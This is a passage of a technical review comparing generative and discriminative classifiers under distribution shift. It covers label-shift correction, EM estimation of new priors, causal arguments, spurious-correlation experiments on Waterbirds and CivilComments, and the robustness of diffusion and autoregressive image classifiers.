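Here n is the number of training examples. The Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how much information the training and test inputs carry about the parameters. For a line through the origin with unknown slope, test inputs with three times the spread of the training inputs make the trace 9, so predicting as precisely as without the shift takes nine times as many training examples. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But if the training inputs carry no information about some combination of parameters, as with "winner" and "prize", I_S has no inverse and the formula gives no guarantee.

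A large neural network can represent almost any posterior, so importance weighting should help it little once there is plenty of data. Importance weighting should help most with small or rigid models, and it requires a bounded density ratio.

### Label shift

In label shift the posterior does change, but anyone who knows the old and new priors can correct it without touching the model. Bayes' rule gives p(x|y) = p_old(y|x) · p_old(x) / p_old(y) before the shift. The same p(x|y) holds afterwards, so one can substitute it into Bayes' rule with the new prior:

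p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x) · [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] · [p_old(x) / p_new(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The new posterior is therefore proportional to the old one times the ratio of the priors.

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients gives one patient a 0.80 probability of being sick, but only 10% of patients at the clinic are sick. The ratio of each class's share at the clinic to its share in training is 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 for "sick" and 0.90/0.50 = 1.8 for "healthy". Multiplying the classifier's probabilities by these ratios gives 0.16 and 0.36, which rescale to 0.31 and 0.69, so the decision changes from "sick" to "healthy".

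A discriminative classifier can thus be corrected as if it were generative, without a density model. For the logistic spam filter, correcting for a drop from 40% spam to 10% lowers the bias from −0.74 to −2.53 and leaves the weight unchanged. The filter then gives a message containing "winner" a spam probability of 0.63, the same as the generative filter does. Many joint distributions share the classifier's posterior, but all those with the same training prior lead to the same correction.

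The original probabilities do need to be right. Naive Bayes counted "winner" and "prize" as separate evidence and gave 0.99. With the new prior it gives 0.96, but the correct figure is 0.63. A generative classifier with a wrong p(x|y) can therefore handle label shift worse than a well-calibrated discriminative one.

### Finding the new prior without labels

The new prior is often unknown because nobody has labelled the new data, and estimating it by counting the classifier's predictions gives a biased answer. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of chest X-rays in its first months and 5% in January. Because of this bias, the real rate in January may not be 5%.

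Their method starts from the classifier's error rates on labelled data. Suppose it catches 60% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of healthy patients. Under label shift these rates stay the same, because they depend only on p(x|y). If q is the new rate of pneumonia, then

0.05 = 0.60 · q + 0.0004 · (1 − q)

and q is 8.3%. With more classes this becomes a system of linear equations, whose coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class for examples of each true class. The classifier may be inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as the matrix has an inverse and every class in the new data also occurs in training. The estimate gets worse as the matrix approaches the point where it has no inverse, which happens when the classifier can't tell some classes apart.

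Epidemiologists used a version of this estimator as early as 1966. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), treat it as the standard procedure and propose another, based on the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with the training prior.
2. Correct the posterior of every new input with the current prior.
3. Average the corrected posteriors, and take the result as the next prior.
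4. Repeat until the prior stops changing.

On the server with 10% spam, 4.8% of messages contain "winner". The estimated spam rate starts at 0.40, falls to 0.35, then 0.31, and eventually reaches 0.10. It falls slowly because a single word gives little information about most messages. With richer inputs, Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in their main simulation.

They trained small neural networks on equal numbers of each class and tested them on unequal ones. The first row below is an artificial problem with two Gaussian classes, and the others are medical datasets.

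| Data | True share of rarer class | EM estimate | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 10% | 14.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Diabetes | 20% | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 20% | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 20% | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The correction recovers most of the improvement that knowing the true prior would give. But on diabetes and liver disorders, always guessing the common class would score 80%, more than the networks score even with the true prior. An exact posterior could never do worse than that guess, so these networks, trained on only 100 cases each, must have estimated probabilities poorly before the correction. The correction adjusts only the prior, so it did not remove those errors.

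EM estimated the prior more accurately than the confusion matrix method did on the artificial data and on two of the three medical datasets, though the two methods led to similar classification accuracy. EM uses the classifier's probabilities, whereas the confusion matrix method uses only its decisions. Correcting when nothing has shifted can do slight harm, so Saerens and colleagues recommend first running a statistical test for a shift. Lipton and colleagues propose a test that compares the classifier's predictions on old and new data.

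Both methods give wrong estimates if p(x|y) has changed. A new scanner that darkens every X-ray might triple the number of positive predictions, and either method would then overestimate the disease's prevalence. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking for this by reweighting the training inputs by the estimated class ratios and comparing them with the new inputs. If the two sets still differ by more than sampling error, something other than the prior has changed.

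### When a correlation breaks

The shift in Waterbirds is harder to correct because the background can stop predicting the bird while the class proportions stay the same. The prior ratio is then 1, so the label-shift correction has no effect.

Suppose, as in the earlier example with the bill, that the background favours its class by 19 to 1, but that the core cue is only a blurry view of the bird, which favours its class by 4 to 1. When the two conflict, the exact posterior for the class that the bird suggests is

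4 / (4 + 19) = 0.17

This is the right answer for the training distribution, and a classifier with this posterior always sides with the background.

| Decision rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy when the background is random | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact training posterior | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Core cue alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Unlimited data would make this worse for both generative and discriminative classifiers, because it would bring them closer to the rule in the first row. If generative classifiers do better on broken correlations, the cause must be limited data, a misspecified model or the course of training.

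Misspecification can even improve accuracy on the conflicting images. Suppose the core cue comes in three copies that always agree, perhaps because the same marking appears on both wings and the tail. Naive Bayes counts each copy separately, so the odds for the bird's class from these cues become 4³ = 64 to 1. The background favours the other class by 19 to 1, which leaves the bird's class with a probability of 0.77. The classifier gets these images right because it has overcounted the evidence from the bird. If the background also came in three copies, the probability would fall to about 0.01. Good worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a generative classifier has modelled the inputs correctly.

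An exact correction requires more information. It treats each combination of bird and background as its own class, which gives Waterbirds four classes, and applies the label-shift formula to them. In training, each mismatched pair makes up 2.5% of the images and each matched pair 47.5%. If all four are equally common in the new data, the ratios are 10 for mismatched pairs and 0.53 for matched pairs, which raises the odds from 4/19 to 4 and the posterior from 0.17 to 0.80. A discriminative network can use this correction too, but someone has to label the backgrounds, as with last-layer retraining.

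### Which conditional stays the same

New inputs alone don't always show which correction to make. Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, and 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of the others have a cough. A coughing patient then has a 7.5% chance of pneumonia. In January the share of patients with a cough rises from 10.7% to 17%. Covariate shift and label shift could explain this rise equally well. Under covariate shift, a coughing patient's chance of pneumonia is still 7.5%. Under label shift, pneumonia has risen to 10% of patients, and a coughing patient's chance of having it is 47%.

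Schölkopf and colleagues argue that knowing what causes what can tell us what carries over under a shift. They assume that the process that produces an effect from its cause is independent of the cause's distribution, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

When the input causes the label, p(y|x) describes the causal process and should stay the same when p(x) changes, which is the case called covariate shift. One example is using a DNA sequence to predict how cells splice genetic material. The sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery stays much the same.

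When the label causes the input, p(x|y) describes the causal process and should stay the same under label shift, when p(y) changes. A person who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, so recognising digits means inferring a cause from its effect. Pneumonia causes the cough, so 47% is the better answer in the clinic. Schölkopf and colleagues call such problems anticausal and generally recommend modelling p(x|y) and applying Bayes' rule.

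They add that p(x|y) may also be simpler than p(y|x). For example, let x = y + noise, with y uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise uniform between 0 and 0.5. The average x for a given y is y + 0.25, which is a straight line. The average y for a given x has slope ½, then 1, then ½ again as x increases, and the bends move if the distribution of y changes.

This is the strongest theoretical case for generative classifiers, because many classification problems are anticausal. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back on the argument, recalls that machine-learning classifiers seemed to predict causes from effects more often than the reverse. But if only p(y) changes, correcting a discriminative classifier with the prior ratio works just as well, so the stability of p(x|y) is a reason to model it only if that model is easier to learn.

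The benchmarks also violate the assumption that p(x|y) stays fixed. A tumour changes how tissue looks, so Camelyon17 is anticausal, yet p(x|y) differs between hospitals because their stains differ. In Waterbirds, the species determines the shape of the bill, but the people who assembled the dataset chose the backgrounds. The density p(x|y) has a stable part and an unstable part, and a classifier that models the whole input learns both. The causal argument supports relying on the stable part rather than modelling the whole input.

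Sometimes the direction itself is unclear. In CivilComments, people read each comment and judged whether it was toxic, so the text caused the label, although one could also say that a writer's hostility caused the text. Many problems mix the two. A doctor diagnoses from risk factors, which are causes of disease, and from symptoms, which are effects. Writing x_C for causes and x_E for effects, Bayes' rule gives

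p(y | x_C, x_E) ∝ p(y | x_C) · p(x_E | y, x_C)

The first factor is discriminative and the second generative. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) shows that covariate shift in this case requires, among other things, that the change of setting does not act directly on the effects. A hospital whose new thermometers read half a degree high would break that condition. Assuming covariate shift therefore means implicitly assuming something about causes.

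Schölkopf and colleagues prove no theorems, and they assume that no hidden factor influences both input and label. Their evidence is about whether extra unlabelled inputs help a classifier. If the input causes the label, p(x) should carry no information about p(y|x), so the extra inputs shouldn't help, but they may if the label causes the input. A meta-analysis of published benchmark results agreed with this prediction, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar findings for language tasks. These results support the independence assumption but don't measure robustness.

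### Networks trained to output a known posterior

Nobody knows the true posterior for natural images, so it is hard to tell how far a network departs from it. Simulations avoid this problem. In *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift*, Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) specified a model, trained networks to do Bayesian inference in it, and then changed the model.

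Shreshtth and colleagues trained two networks whose inputs were entire small datasets. Each dataset was generated from a linear equation, and the networks had to estimate its 20 coefficients. The coefficients were drawn from a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 9, and the observations had Gaussian noise with variance 1. Training minimised squared error, so the ideal output was the posterior mean. The researchers generated 6,000 such datasets and held back 600 for testing. One network, Deep Sets, summarises each observation and adds up the summaries. The other, a Set Transformer, can also compare observations with one another.

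They then tested both networks with other kinds of noise without retraining them. The table shows the squared error, summed over the coefficients, after 500 passes through the training data.

| Noise at test time | Deep Sets | Set Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, as in training | 3.65 | 0.81 |
| Asymmetric | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| Several peaks | 4.35 | 0.96 |

Asymmetric noise made no real difference, and noise with several peaks raised the error by 18 to 19%. The choice of network had a much larger effect, with a more than fourfold difference between the two networks.

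The asymmetric result is less impressive than it seems, because an exact copy of the training posterior would also have shown no loss. The asymmetric noise is an exponential variable minus 1, so it has mean 0 and variance 1, like the Gaussian noise. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the exact posterior mean is a linear function of the observed outcomes, so its average squared error depends only on the mean and variance of the noise. It would no longer have been the best estimator, though, because the new noise never falls below −1 and a posterior for the new model could rule out any coefficients that imply a lower value. The networks kept their old accuracy but could not use this bound to improve on it.

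For the noise with several peaks, the January version of the study gives neither the variance nor the error of the exact training posterior, so some of the extra error may come from a noisier problem and not from the networks. That version concludes that error under such shifts "remains largely uncharacterized". A revised version describes the Set Transformer more cautiously, as highly sensitive to its weights, and reports difficulty across varied kinds of noise.

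The robustness test kept the prior over coefficients fixed, so it had no counterpart to label shift. Another experiment suggests that changing the prior could matter more. Its coefficients came from a fixed list of vectors, the same in training and testing. The Set Transformer did better when it had fewer possible answers to learn, with an error of 0.35 for five vectors and 7.11 for fifty. If a test dataset had used a vector missing from the list, even the exact posterior would have given that vector zero probability, and multiplying by a ratio of priors could not have corrected this.

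## Does modelling the whole input reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Since generative and discriminative classifiers would share a posterior under ideal conditions, only experiments can show whether one kind relies less on shortcuts. Two teams have tested this, first on artificial data where they controlled the shortcut and then on CivilComments. Li, Kumar and Pathak conclude that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts, but Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, conclude that they often rely on shortcuts more than discriminative classifiers do. Differences between the artificial experiments explain much of the disagreement. On CivilComments, the results probably disagree because the classifiers differ in how readily they label a comment toxic.

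### One reliable feature and one shortcut

Li and colleagues give each example a label y of −1 or +1 and an input with three parts:

x_core = y + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.15

x_spu = yB with probability 0.9, and −yB otherwise

x_noise = about a thousand Gaussian numbers unrelated to y

The core feature separates the classes almost perfectly, because a value would have to fall more than six standard deviations from its mean to cause an error. The spurious feature is wrong one time in ten. Its scale B affects how easily a classifier learns to use it, but not how often the feature is right.

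In one experiment with 1,024 noise features of variance 0.36, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which is generative, and logistic regression, which is discriminative, had similar in-distribution accuracy. LDA was about as accurate when the spurious feature pointed to the wrong class as when it pointed to the right one, while logistic regression did much worse. With as few as 16 training examples, LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature, whereas logistic regression needed thousands to do the same.

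Logistic regression does badly here because it can memorise examples with small weights. When a linear rule can fit every training example, gradient descent moves towards the rule with the widest margin, meaning the smallest weights that keep all examples a fixed distance from the boundary. Each example's noise vector has length about √(1,024 × 0.36) = 19. Raising an example's score by 1 takes a weight of about 1 on the core feature, but a weight vector of length only 1/19 along that example's own noise. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the spurious feature for most examples and memorises the exceptions, much as the ResNet-50 did with the 56 waterbirds on land.

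When Li and colleagues raised σ to 0.6, LDA instead did consistently worse than logistic regression, both in-distribution and under shift. Their explanation is that a generative classifier gives less weight to features that vary a lot within a class, so it favours the core feature only when that feature varies very little.

At σ = 0.6 the core feature alone still gives 95% accuracy, more than the shortcut's 90%, so the shortcut has not become the better feature. Working out what each method learns from unlimited data shows another cause. LDA weights a feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. The spurious feature has means of ±0.8B and a variance of 0.36B², so it adds or subtracts

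1.6B × B / 0.36B² = 4.4

in log-odds. The correct amount is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. LDA counts the shortcut twice over because it treats a feature with two possible values as if it followed a bell curve. The core feature contributes 2x/σ², which for a typical x of 1 is 89 when σ is 0.15 but only 5.6 when σ is 0.6. The overcounting makes no difference in the first case and a large one in the second.

| Rule learned from unlimited data, σ = 0.6 | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the shortcut is wrong |
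|---|---|---|
| Core feature alone | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Logistic regression (exact posterior) | 97.5% | 84.3% |
| LDA | 96.2% | 63.1% |

LDA's preference for consistent features is real, but it doesn't come from an accurate model of the input.

Li and colleagues map these effects in what they call generalization phase diagrams. Each diagram fixes σ and uses 32 training examples. One axis is the scale of the shortcut, the other is the variance of the noise, and the colour of each point shows which method did better in-distribution and which did better under shift. Three regions cover nearly all of the area:

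- With strong noise, LDA is better on both counts because logistic regression overfits.
- With weak noise, logistic regression is better on both.
- With moderate noise and a strong enough shortcut, logistic regression is better in-distribution and LDA is better under shift.

As σ grows, LDA relies more on the spurious and noise features. Li and colleagues say that neither method is better everywhere. They place Waterbirds and FMoW in the first region, CelebA and CivilComments in the third, and Camelyon17 on the border between the two. But they did this after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the scale of a shortcut and the variance of the noise are hard to identify in real images or text. Developers therefore can't yet use the diagrams to choose a classifier for a new dataset.

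### Networks of matched size

Kasa and colleagues object to comparing LDA with logistic regression because LDA's solution is calculated from an exact formula, while logistic regression's is found step by step. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the objective with the effect of the fitting procedure. They instead trained two neural networks by gradient descent on similar data, again with a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time.

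The discriminative network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers that outputs a score for each class. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and 17,410 parameters. The generative network is a MADE (masked autoencoder for distribution estimation). It takes the class as an extra input and predicts each feature from the ones before it, as a label-first language model does with words. For each feature, it outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian. Masks switch off every connection through which a feature could influence its own prediction. The network classifies by Bayes' rule. It has 18,440 parameters, including the masked ones.

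The MLP learned a nearly straight boundary that followed the core feature, and it had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than MADE at every training-set size. MADE learned a curved boundary that favoured the majority examples, and more data did not fully correct it. Kasa and colleagues found the same pattern in two transformers with a shared backbone. One attended to all the features at once and predicted the label, and the other predicted each feature from the earlier ones.

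These experiments show that generative training does not guarantee protection from shortcuts, even when size and fitting procedure are matched. They are weaker evidence about generative modelling in general, because both generative networks make a wrong assumption about the shortcut. Within a class, the spurious feature has two peaks, with 90% of examples around one and 10% around the other, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. LDA's assumptions do not match the toy data exactly either, for the same reason. The MLP needs no assumption about the distribution of the inputs. Giving MADE a two-peaked output would help separate the effect of modelling the input from the effect of modelling it wrongly, but neither paper includes this experiment.

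Kasa and colleagues instead argue that the classifier gets examples that break the correlation wrong because they have a low probability under their true class. But a low probability is not enough for an error, since the example must also be more probable under the wrong class. Kim, Wi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization*, do find that diffusion classifiers are less accurate on unusual images, but they did not test whether a shortcut was responsible.

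Noise also has opposite effects in the two toy experiments. Li and colleagues found that strong noise hurt logistic regression more than the generative classifier. Kasa and colleagues found that adding up to 64 noise features brought MADE close to chance and barely affected the MLP. This is probably because logistic regression can memorise the training examples when noise features far outnumber them, whereas MADE has to learn a distribution for every noise feature, and small false differences between the classes add up. If MADE was also near chance in-distribution, the cause there was a poor density model, since relying on the shortcut alone would have given 90% accuracy.

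The core feature's reliability probably also explains part of the conflict. Kasa and colleagues varied the distance of the feature's class means from zero between 0.25 and 1.25, and MADE's results hardly changed. If the feature's standard deviation was 1, for example, even the strongest version was less reliable than the one in the test where LDA did worse than logistic regression, so this result may not count against Li and colleagues' explanation, although it seems to.

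Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) had already found, in *Chroma-VAE*, that a generative model can fail when the core feature is unreliable. They coloured handwritten digits so that the digit matched the label 75% of the time and the colour matched it 90% of the time. When they reversed the colours at test time, a standard discriminative network scored 17.8%, and a classifier that also learned to reconstruct the image scored 13.2%. Even the exact posterior gives more weight to the colour than to the digit here, just as it gives more weight to the background than to the blurry bird in the earlier example. The reconstructing classifier combined p(x) with p(y|x), but Yang and colleagues report that models of p(x|y) did just as poorly in a further test.

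### Film reviews in two styles

Kasa and colleagues created a text shortcut using SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They had a language model rewrite the sentences in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English while keeping the sentiment. In the most skewed training set, 90% of positive sentences were in slang and 90% of negative ones were Shakespearean. In the test set, the style was random.

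Kasa and colleagues compared BERT, a discriminative encoder, with GPT-2, a language model that they used generatively by putting the label before the text. With the 90/10 split, BERT's worst-group accuracy was about 27% and GPT-2's was close to zero. Both are far below chance, so the classifiers relied heavily on style. They also report an overall accuracy of about 90% for each model. With four equally common groups, a classifier that fails completely on one can score at most 75%, so the 90% figure presumably comes from data that kept the training correlation.

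GPT-2 did worse than BERT at every level of correlation between style and sentiment, and the gap grew with the correlation, as one would expect if GPT-2 relied more on the shortcut. But it did worse even at a 50/50 split, where style does not predict sentiment, so at least part of the gap has another cause. The two models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so Kasa and colleagues treat this experiment only as supporting evidence.

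### The same comments with opposite results

Both teams tested models on CivilComments, where the groups combine toxicity with the mention of an identity such as "Muslim" or "female". Li and colleagues compared models of matched size on this dataset by moving the label within a single language model, although Kasa and colleagues say that earlier studies lacked such comparisons. The table shows Li and colleagues' results beside those for Kasa and colleagues' large models, which have about 120 million parameters. All the models in the table were trained from scratch.

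| Classifier | Li, average | Li, worst group | Kasa, average | Kasa, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 91.4% | 35.7% | 91.9% | 42.2% |
| Label after the text | 91.7% | 35.4% | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| Label before the text | 79.8% | 61.4% | 90.0% | 36.7% |

Only the model in the last row is a generative classifier in the strict sense. The one in the middle row classifies in one pass by picking the most probable label at the end of the text. Li and colleagues found that putting the label first raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points, but Kasa and colleagues found that doing so lowered it by 17 points.

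Several possible explanations fail here. The core feature can't be more reliable in one study than in the other, because both use the same dataset. No classifier in the table has a closed-form solution, so that objection applies only to the toy experiments, where it has some force. Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Modeling p(x)*, found that LDA usually lost its accuracy advantage over logistic regression when they contaminated Gaussian data with a few extreme values. But LDA also lost to logistic regression at σ = 0.6, even though it still had its closed-form solution.

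Pretraining does not explain the conflict either, since neither set of results in the table uses it. Kasa and colleagues also tested pretrained versions, and the generative classifier again did worse than BERT (32.8% against 44.8%). Pretraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered the one-pass GPT-2's by 13.4. All of these text experiments used a single random seed, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

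### How readily a classifier calls a comment toxic

The remaining candidate is the lower average accuracy of Li and colleagues' generative classifier. Its accuracy is 79.8%, but a program that never flagged anything would score about 88.6%, because that share of the test comments is harmless. Only about 11.4% of the comments are toxic, so at least 8.8 points of the classifier's 20.2% error rate must come from flagging harmless ones. When a classifier flags few comments, its worst group is almost certainly a toxic one, and flagging more will improve accuracy on that group whatever features the classifier uses.

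Leaving out the prior, as Li and colleagues' classifier does, has this effect. If the classifier used the true class proportions, it would flag a text only when the text was at least 7.8 times as probable under the "toxic" label as under the other.

A rough calculation suggests that the threshold alone could account for the gain. Suppose a discriminative classifier gives each comment a score, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Its average accuracy of 91.4% then corresponds to class means 1.8 apart and a threshold of 2.04. A worst toxic group at 35.7% has a mean score of 1.67. Moving the threshold to 0.9, halfway between the class means, gives these results:

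| | Threshold 2.04 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91.4% | 81.6% |
| Worst toxic group | 35.7% | 78% |
| Harmless comments that mention the group | 94% | 66% |

The last row assumes that such comments have a mean score of 0.5, because the classifier treats the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. The worst group is now at 66%, slightly better than the generative classifier's 61.4%, although the scores are the same and the classifier relies on the shortcut exactly as before. This is an inference from an invented distribution of scores, and neither paper tests it. Testing it would only require comparing the two classifiers at thresholds that give the same average accuracy.

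The trend line behind Li and colleagues' claim of effective robustness is inconclusive, because a discriminative training run with 80% average accuracy usually produces a worse classifier, not a good one with a lower threshold.

The two teams also used different metrics to select their models. Li and colleagues used class-balanced accuracy, which gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which weights each class by its size and so depends mostly on the harmless comments. Suppose one version of a classifier catches 45% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, while another catches 75% and wrongly flags 18%. The first has the better weighted F1 (0.91 against 0.84), and the second has the better balanced accuracy (78.5% against 71.5%). However, selection is limited to the versions that training produces. Li and colleagues also selected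 their discriminative models by balanced accuracy, and those still averaged over 90%.

Kasa and colleagues describe their generative classifier as assuming equal priors, but it may also have used a different prior in practice, because the sum it maximises starts with the label itself and so may include the label's own probability. The performance of their smallest generative model is consistent with this. Its 0% worst-group accuracy, 88.6% average accuracy and weighted F1 of 0.833 are exactly what a program would score by calling every comment harmless, so the 0% is not evidence of a shortcut. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues also found in their earlier study of text classifiers that one-layer generative models learned almost nothing.

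For the larger models, the middle column below gives the estimated share of toxic comments each classifier caught, calculated from its average accuracy and weighted F1. These estimates have an uncertainty of about two points.

| Large model | Toxic comments caught | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50% | 42.2% |
| GPT-2, label before the text | 43% | 36.7% |
| GPT-2, label after the text | 60% | 54.0% |
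| Masked language model, one pass | 60% | 44.2% |

The generative classifier's worst group is 6 points below its rate for all toxic comments, and BERT's is 8 points below. In the medium and pretrained versions, the gap is 4 to 5 points for the generative classifier and 10 to 11 for BERT. If the worst group is a toxic one, the generative classifier did worse mainly because it missed more toxic comments of every kind. These figures do not show that it relied more on the mention of an identity, which is the explanation Kasa and colleagues suggest.

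CivilComments is therefore weak evidence for either team's conclusion. The threshold does not fully explain the results, because the masked language model caught as many toxic comments as the one-pass GPT-2 but scored 10 points lower on the worst group.

### Generative training with a one-pass answer

Kasa and colleagues regard one-pass classifiers as a promising compromise. These classifiers learn from the text as well as the labels, but they predict the label directly in a single pass instead of scoring the whole text under each label. The researchers attribute the classifiers' good results to this method of prediction.

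The number of passes cannot be the reason. One could also score the whole sequence under each label with a model that has the label at the end, and the score would be

log p(x) + log p(y|x)

The first term is the same for every label, so the decision would not change. The difference must come from training, where the label's position determines whether the model learns p(y|x) or p(x|y).

Placing the label last plausibly helps because the model then makes only one prediction about the label. A model of p(x|y) has to compare the probabilities of every word under two labels, and small errors accumulate. If each word's log-ratio has a random error of 0.1, the total over 100 words is typically off by 1, enough to change the odds by a factor of 2.7. With little data, however, a model with the label last has few examples of label prediction to learn from. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues found that placing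 the label last was generally worse on small training sets and better on large ones.

Whether it also helps with shortcuts is unclear. The same recipe gave 35.4% accuracy on the worst group in one study and 54.0% in the other, with almost equal average accuracy. The threshold could still explain much of this difference, because average accuracy changes little near its maximum. In the bell-curve example, lowering the threshold from 2.04 to 1.7 raises the share of toxic comments caught from 41% to 54% and lowers average accuracy by only 0.6 points. Model size may matter too, since Li and colleagues' language models had at most 42 million parameters.

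The one-pass design has a clearer advantage in privacy. Makroo and colleagues tried to tell from a text classifier's outputs whether a given example had been in its training data. Their best attack using only output probabilities reached 0.81 against label-first generative models and 0.62 against discriminative ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a separate comparison of large models, a similar attack reached 0.77 with the label first and 0.55 with the label last and a one-pass answer. When the label-last model instead scored the whole text under each label, the attack reached 0.95, because those scores include p(x), which reflects how familiar the text is to the model.

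## Is the robustness of diffusion classifiers due to generative modelling?

Most of the evidence that generative image classifiers are robust comes from diffusion models, which differ from ordinary classifiers in more than their objective. They are trained on images with added noise, and many were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. They also score each class by averaging errors over many noisy copies of the image, whereas a ResNet runs once. Each of these differences could make a classifier more robust, whether or not modelling p(x|y) does.

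### Other generative classifiers on the same shifts

Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, compare a diffusion classifier with three other generative classifiers and with ResNets and vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. Their main alternative is a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which describes an image from coarse to fine. An encoder turns the image into a series of token grids, r₁ to r_K, each more detailed than the last. The model predicts each grid from the coarser ones and the class:

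log p(x|y) = Σ_k log p(r_k | r_1, …, r_{k−1}, y)

Running the network once per class gives the whole sum. To save computation, Chen and colleagues first use only the six coarsest grids to narrow 100 classes to ten, then use the full sum to narrow those to three. For the final choice, they combine the likelihoods of three slightly noisy copies of the image, because noise too faint to see can change 69% of the tokens. They also fine-tune the model to make each image more probable under its true class and less probable under a wrong one.

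The improved classifier needs about 4,650 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) per image, compared with about 415,000 for the diffusion classifier and 8 for a ResNet-101.

The other two generative classifiers are flow models. IBINN, a normalising flow, maps each image to a point in a space where the classes form Gaussian clusters. MeanFlow learns to move a noisy image towards a clean one. The table gives accuracies in percent.

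| Classifier | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 90.3 | 80.6 | 38.3 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 16.2 |
| VAR, improved | 89.3 | 79.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 |
| IBINN | 51.1 | 40.9 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| MeanFlow | 50.3 | 44.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 90.0 | 81.3 | 40.9 | 46.1 | 30.6 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 92.1 | 84.8 | 44.6 | 50.3 | 37.0 | 6.8 |
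| ViT-L/32 | 91.9 | 83.9 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 30.4 | 14.4 |

The diffusion and VAR classifiers differ in accuracy by one point on ordinary photographs and by almost twenty points on sketches. Chen and colleagues used only ten images per class for the shifted test sets, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about plus or minus three points. The gap between the two generative classifiers on sketches is much too large to be due to chance, but the diffusion classifier's lead over ResNet-101 on sketches could be due to chance. ResNet-34 is a fairer comparison because its accuracy on ordinary photographs is almost the same as the diffusion classifier's, and the diffusion classifier leads it by 7.6 points on sketches.

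The diffusion classifier has no such lead on most of the other shifts. It scores slightly below ResNet-34 on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, even though ImageNet-R also contains many drawings. It beats every ResNet on ImageNet-A, but that test is unfair to ResNets, and the best vision transformer scored 21.7%.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion classifier trained on ImageNet was less robust than discriminative networks. They used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures resembling ImageNet photographs, then added snow or a cartoon style in small steps. On about 12,000 of these images, the diffusion classifier lost an average of 10.6 points of accuracy, compared with 7 for a vision transformer with ordinary supervised training and 5 for one that had first learned to fill in hidden patches of images. The gap grew as the changes became stronger.

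### Does the robustness come from denoising?

Chen and colleagues infer that the diffusion classifier's robustness to sketches probably comes from denoising training rather than the generative objective, because the VAR model and the normalising flow are also generative but lack this robustness. Their results show that a generative objective is not enough to produce it, but are weaker evidence that denoising does.

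Both flow models misclassify about half of the ordinary photographs, so they provide little evidence here. If anything, they count against the inference, because MeanFlow learns from noisy images yet scores 3.9% on sketches, while IBINN, which has no denoising objective, scores 14.6% with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Autoregressive classifiers can also do better on sketches than the VAR model's 34.0%. Without the fine-tuning, and with ten noisy copies per image instead of three, the same model reaches 40.4% on sketches and 88.3% on ordinary photographs. Adding the fine-tuning to that version raises accuracy on photographs to 89.7% but lowers accuracy on sketches to 36.0%. So about a third of the gap to the diffusion classifier comes from the fine-tuning, which is partly discriminative, and from scoring with fewer noisy copies. The remaining 13 points could come from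 the encoder, the network or the order of prediction.

The any-order classifier of Sudakov and colleagues is a better test, because it has no denoising objective either. These are the results for their largest models, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| Classifier | Learns to remove noise | ImageNet | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion (DiT) | Yes | 77.2% | 36.7% |
| Flow matching (SiT) | Yes | 69.7% | 22.3% |
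| VAR, improved | No | 71.9% | 14.3% |
| Any order | No | 81.3% | 45.9% |
| DINOv2 (discriminative) | No | 82.7% | 35.4% |

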